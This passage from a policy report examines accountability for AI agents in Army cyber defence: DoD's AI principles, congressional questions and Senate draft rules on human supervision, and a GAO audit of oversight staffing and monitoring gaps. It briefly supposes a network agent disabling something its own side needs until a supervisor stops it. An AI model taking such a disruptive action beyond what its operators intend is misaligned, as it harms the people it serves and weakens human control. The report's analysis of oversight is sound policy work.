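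The principle of reliability is less discussed but probably more useful here. It requires each AI capability to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. Under this principle, the Army would find it hard to defend putting a new model into the agent without retesting it. Much still depends on the word "appropriate", which qualifies both the judgement personnel must exercise and the understanding they must have.

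Ordinary cybersecurity rules also apply, so an investigator would know to start with the authorizing official who signed to accept the agent's security risk.

International promises have added little accountability so far. President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. In its account of the meeting, China called for AI to remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement contained that agreement.

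### Congress and the auditors

Congress has asked mostly about weapons. In his letter of 12 June, Gallego gave the defence secretary two weeks to answer six questions about the planned revision of Directive 3000.09. He asked how the department would prevent friendly fire and civilian harm, whether adversaries might cause incidents to turn host countries against US bases, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons in their territory. He did not ask about cyber operations. When NOTUS interviewed Gallego about a week later, the defence secretary's office had not replied.

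His question about friendly fire is closest to the depot case, in which the Army's own software disables something the Army needs. His worry about manipulation also applies, since investigators might blame a software fault or a careless operator for an isolation that an adversary caused.

The Senate Armed Services Committee included more detailed rules in the draft of the annual defence bill it finished on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would require covered systems to allow human supervision, let operators intervene or stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. It would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought the Senate rules faced an uncertain path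 through Congress.

A repository like that would be valuable to ARCYBER if it covered network agents. If the supervisor had stopped the agent with ten seconds to spare, the depot would have noticed nothing, but another command with the same agent could have learned from the near miss. However, the provisions are mainly about autonomous weapons and the use of force, and might not cover an agent that defends a network. The existing duty to report to Congress each year on lethal autonomous weapons doesn't cover a host analyst agent, which is plainly not such a weapon.

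Another section of the Senate draft would have the Pentagon study whether using AI erodes the skills that service members need. This matters for accountability in the long term because a supervisor who has spent years watching agents, and has rarely investigated an intrusion herself, may lack the skill to tell when she should overrule an agent, even if she has the authority to do so.

The broadest outside check so far is a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. *Artificial Intelligence: Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026), published on 14 October, examines how the Department of Defense puts its AI principles into practice. The office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance for the whole department, while the Army and the other components are responsible for carrying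 it out. That office reported to the deputy defence secretary until August 2025, when it moved under the department's head of research and engineering.

Its responsible AI team had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a website's summary of the audit, reports that one of the 10 posts was for an AI ethicist and that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Checking every agent at ARCYBER was never the team's job, and even 10 people could not have done it. But a team of three can offer much less help to a command that is writing its own rules.

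The department's council for coordinating this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter. Officials from four components told GAO auditors that they had problems during that period that coordination could have eased. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem.

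GAO also surveyed 10 parts of the military, including the Army and US Cyber Command, about one use of AI each. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. But three of the 10 respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four had not identified its operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO cautioned that its 10 hand-picked cases do not represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February. Still, ARCYBER may share some of the respondents' complaints. The Marine Corps reported that tools for responsible AI were unavailable on classified systems, and the Air Force reported that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models.

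The survey ran from June to August 2025, about eight months before ARCYBER set up Task Force Lexington, so the Army's answers cannot have been about the task force's agents. GAO employs auditors with security clearances, and a congressional committee could ask them to examine the board's minutes, the sandbox results and the operators' logs without making any of it public.
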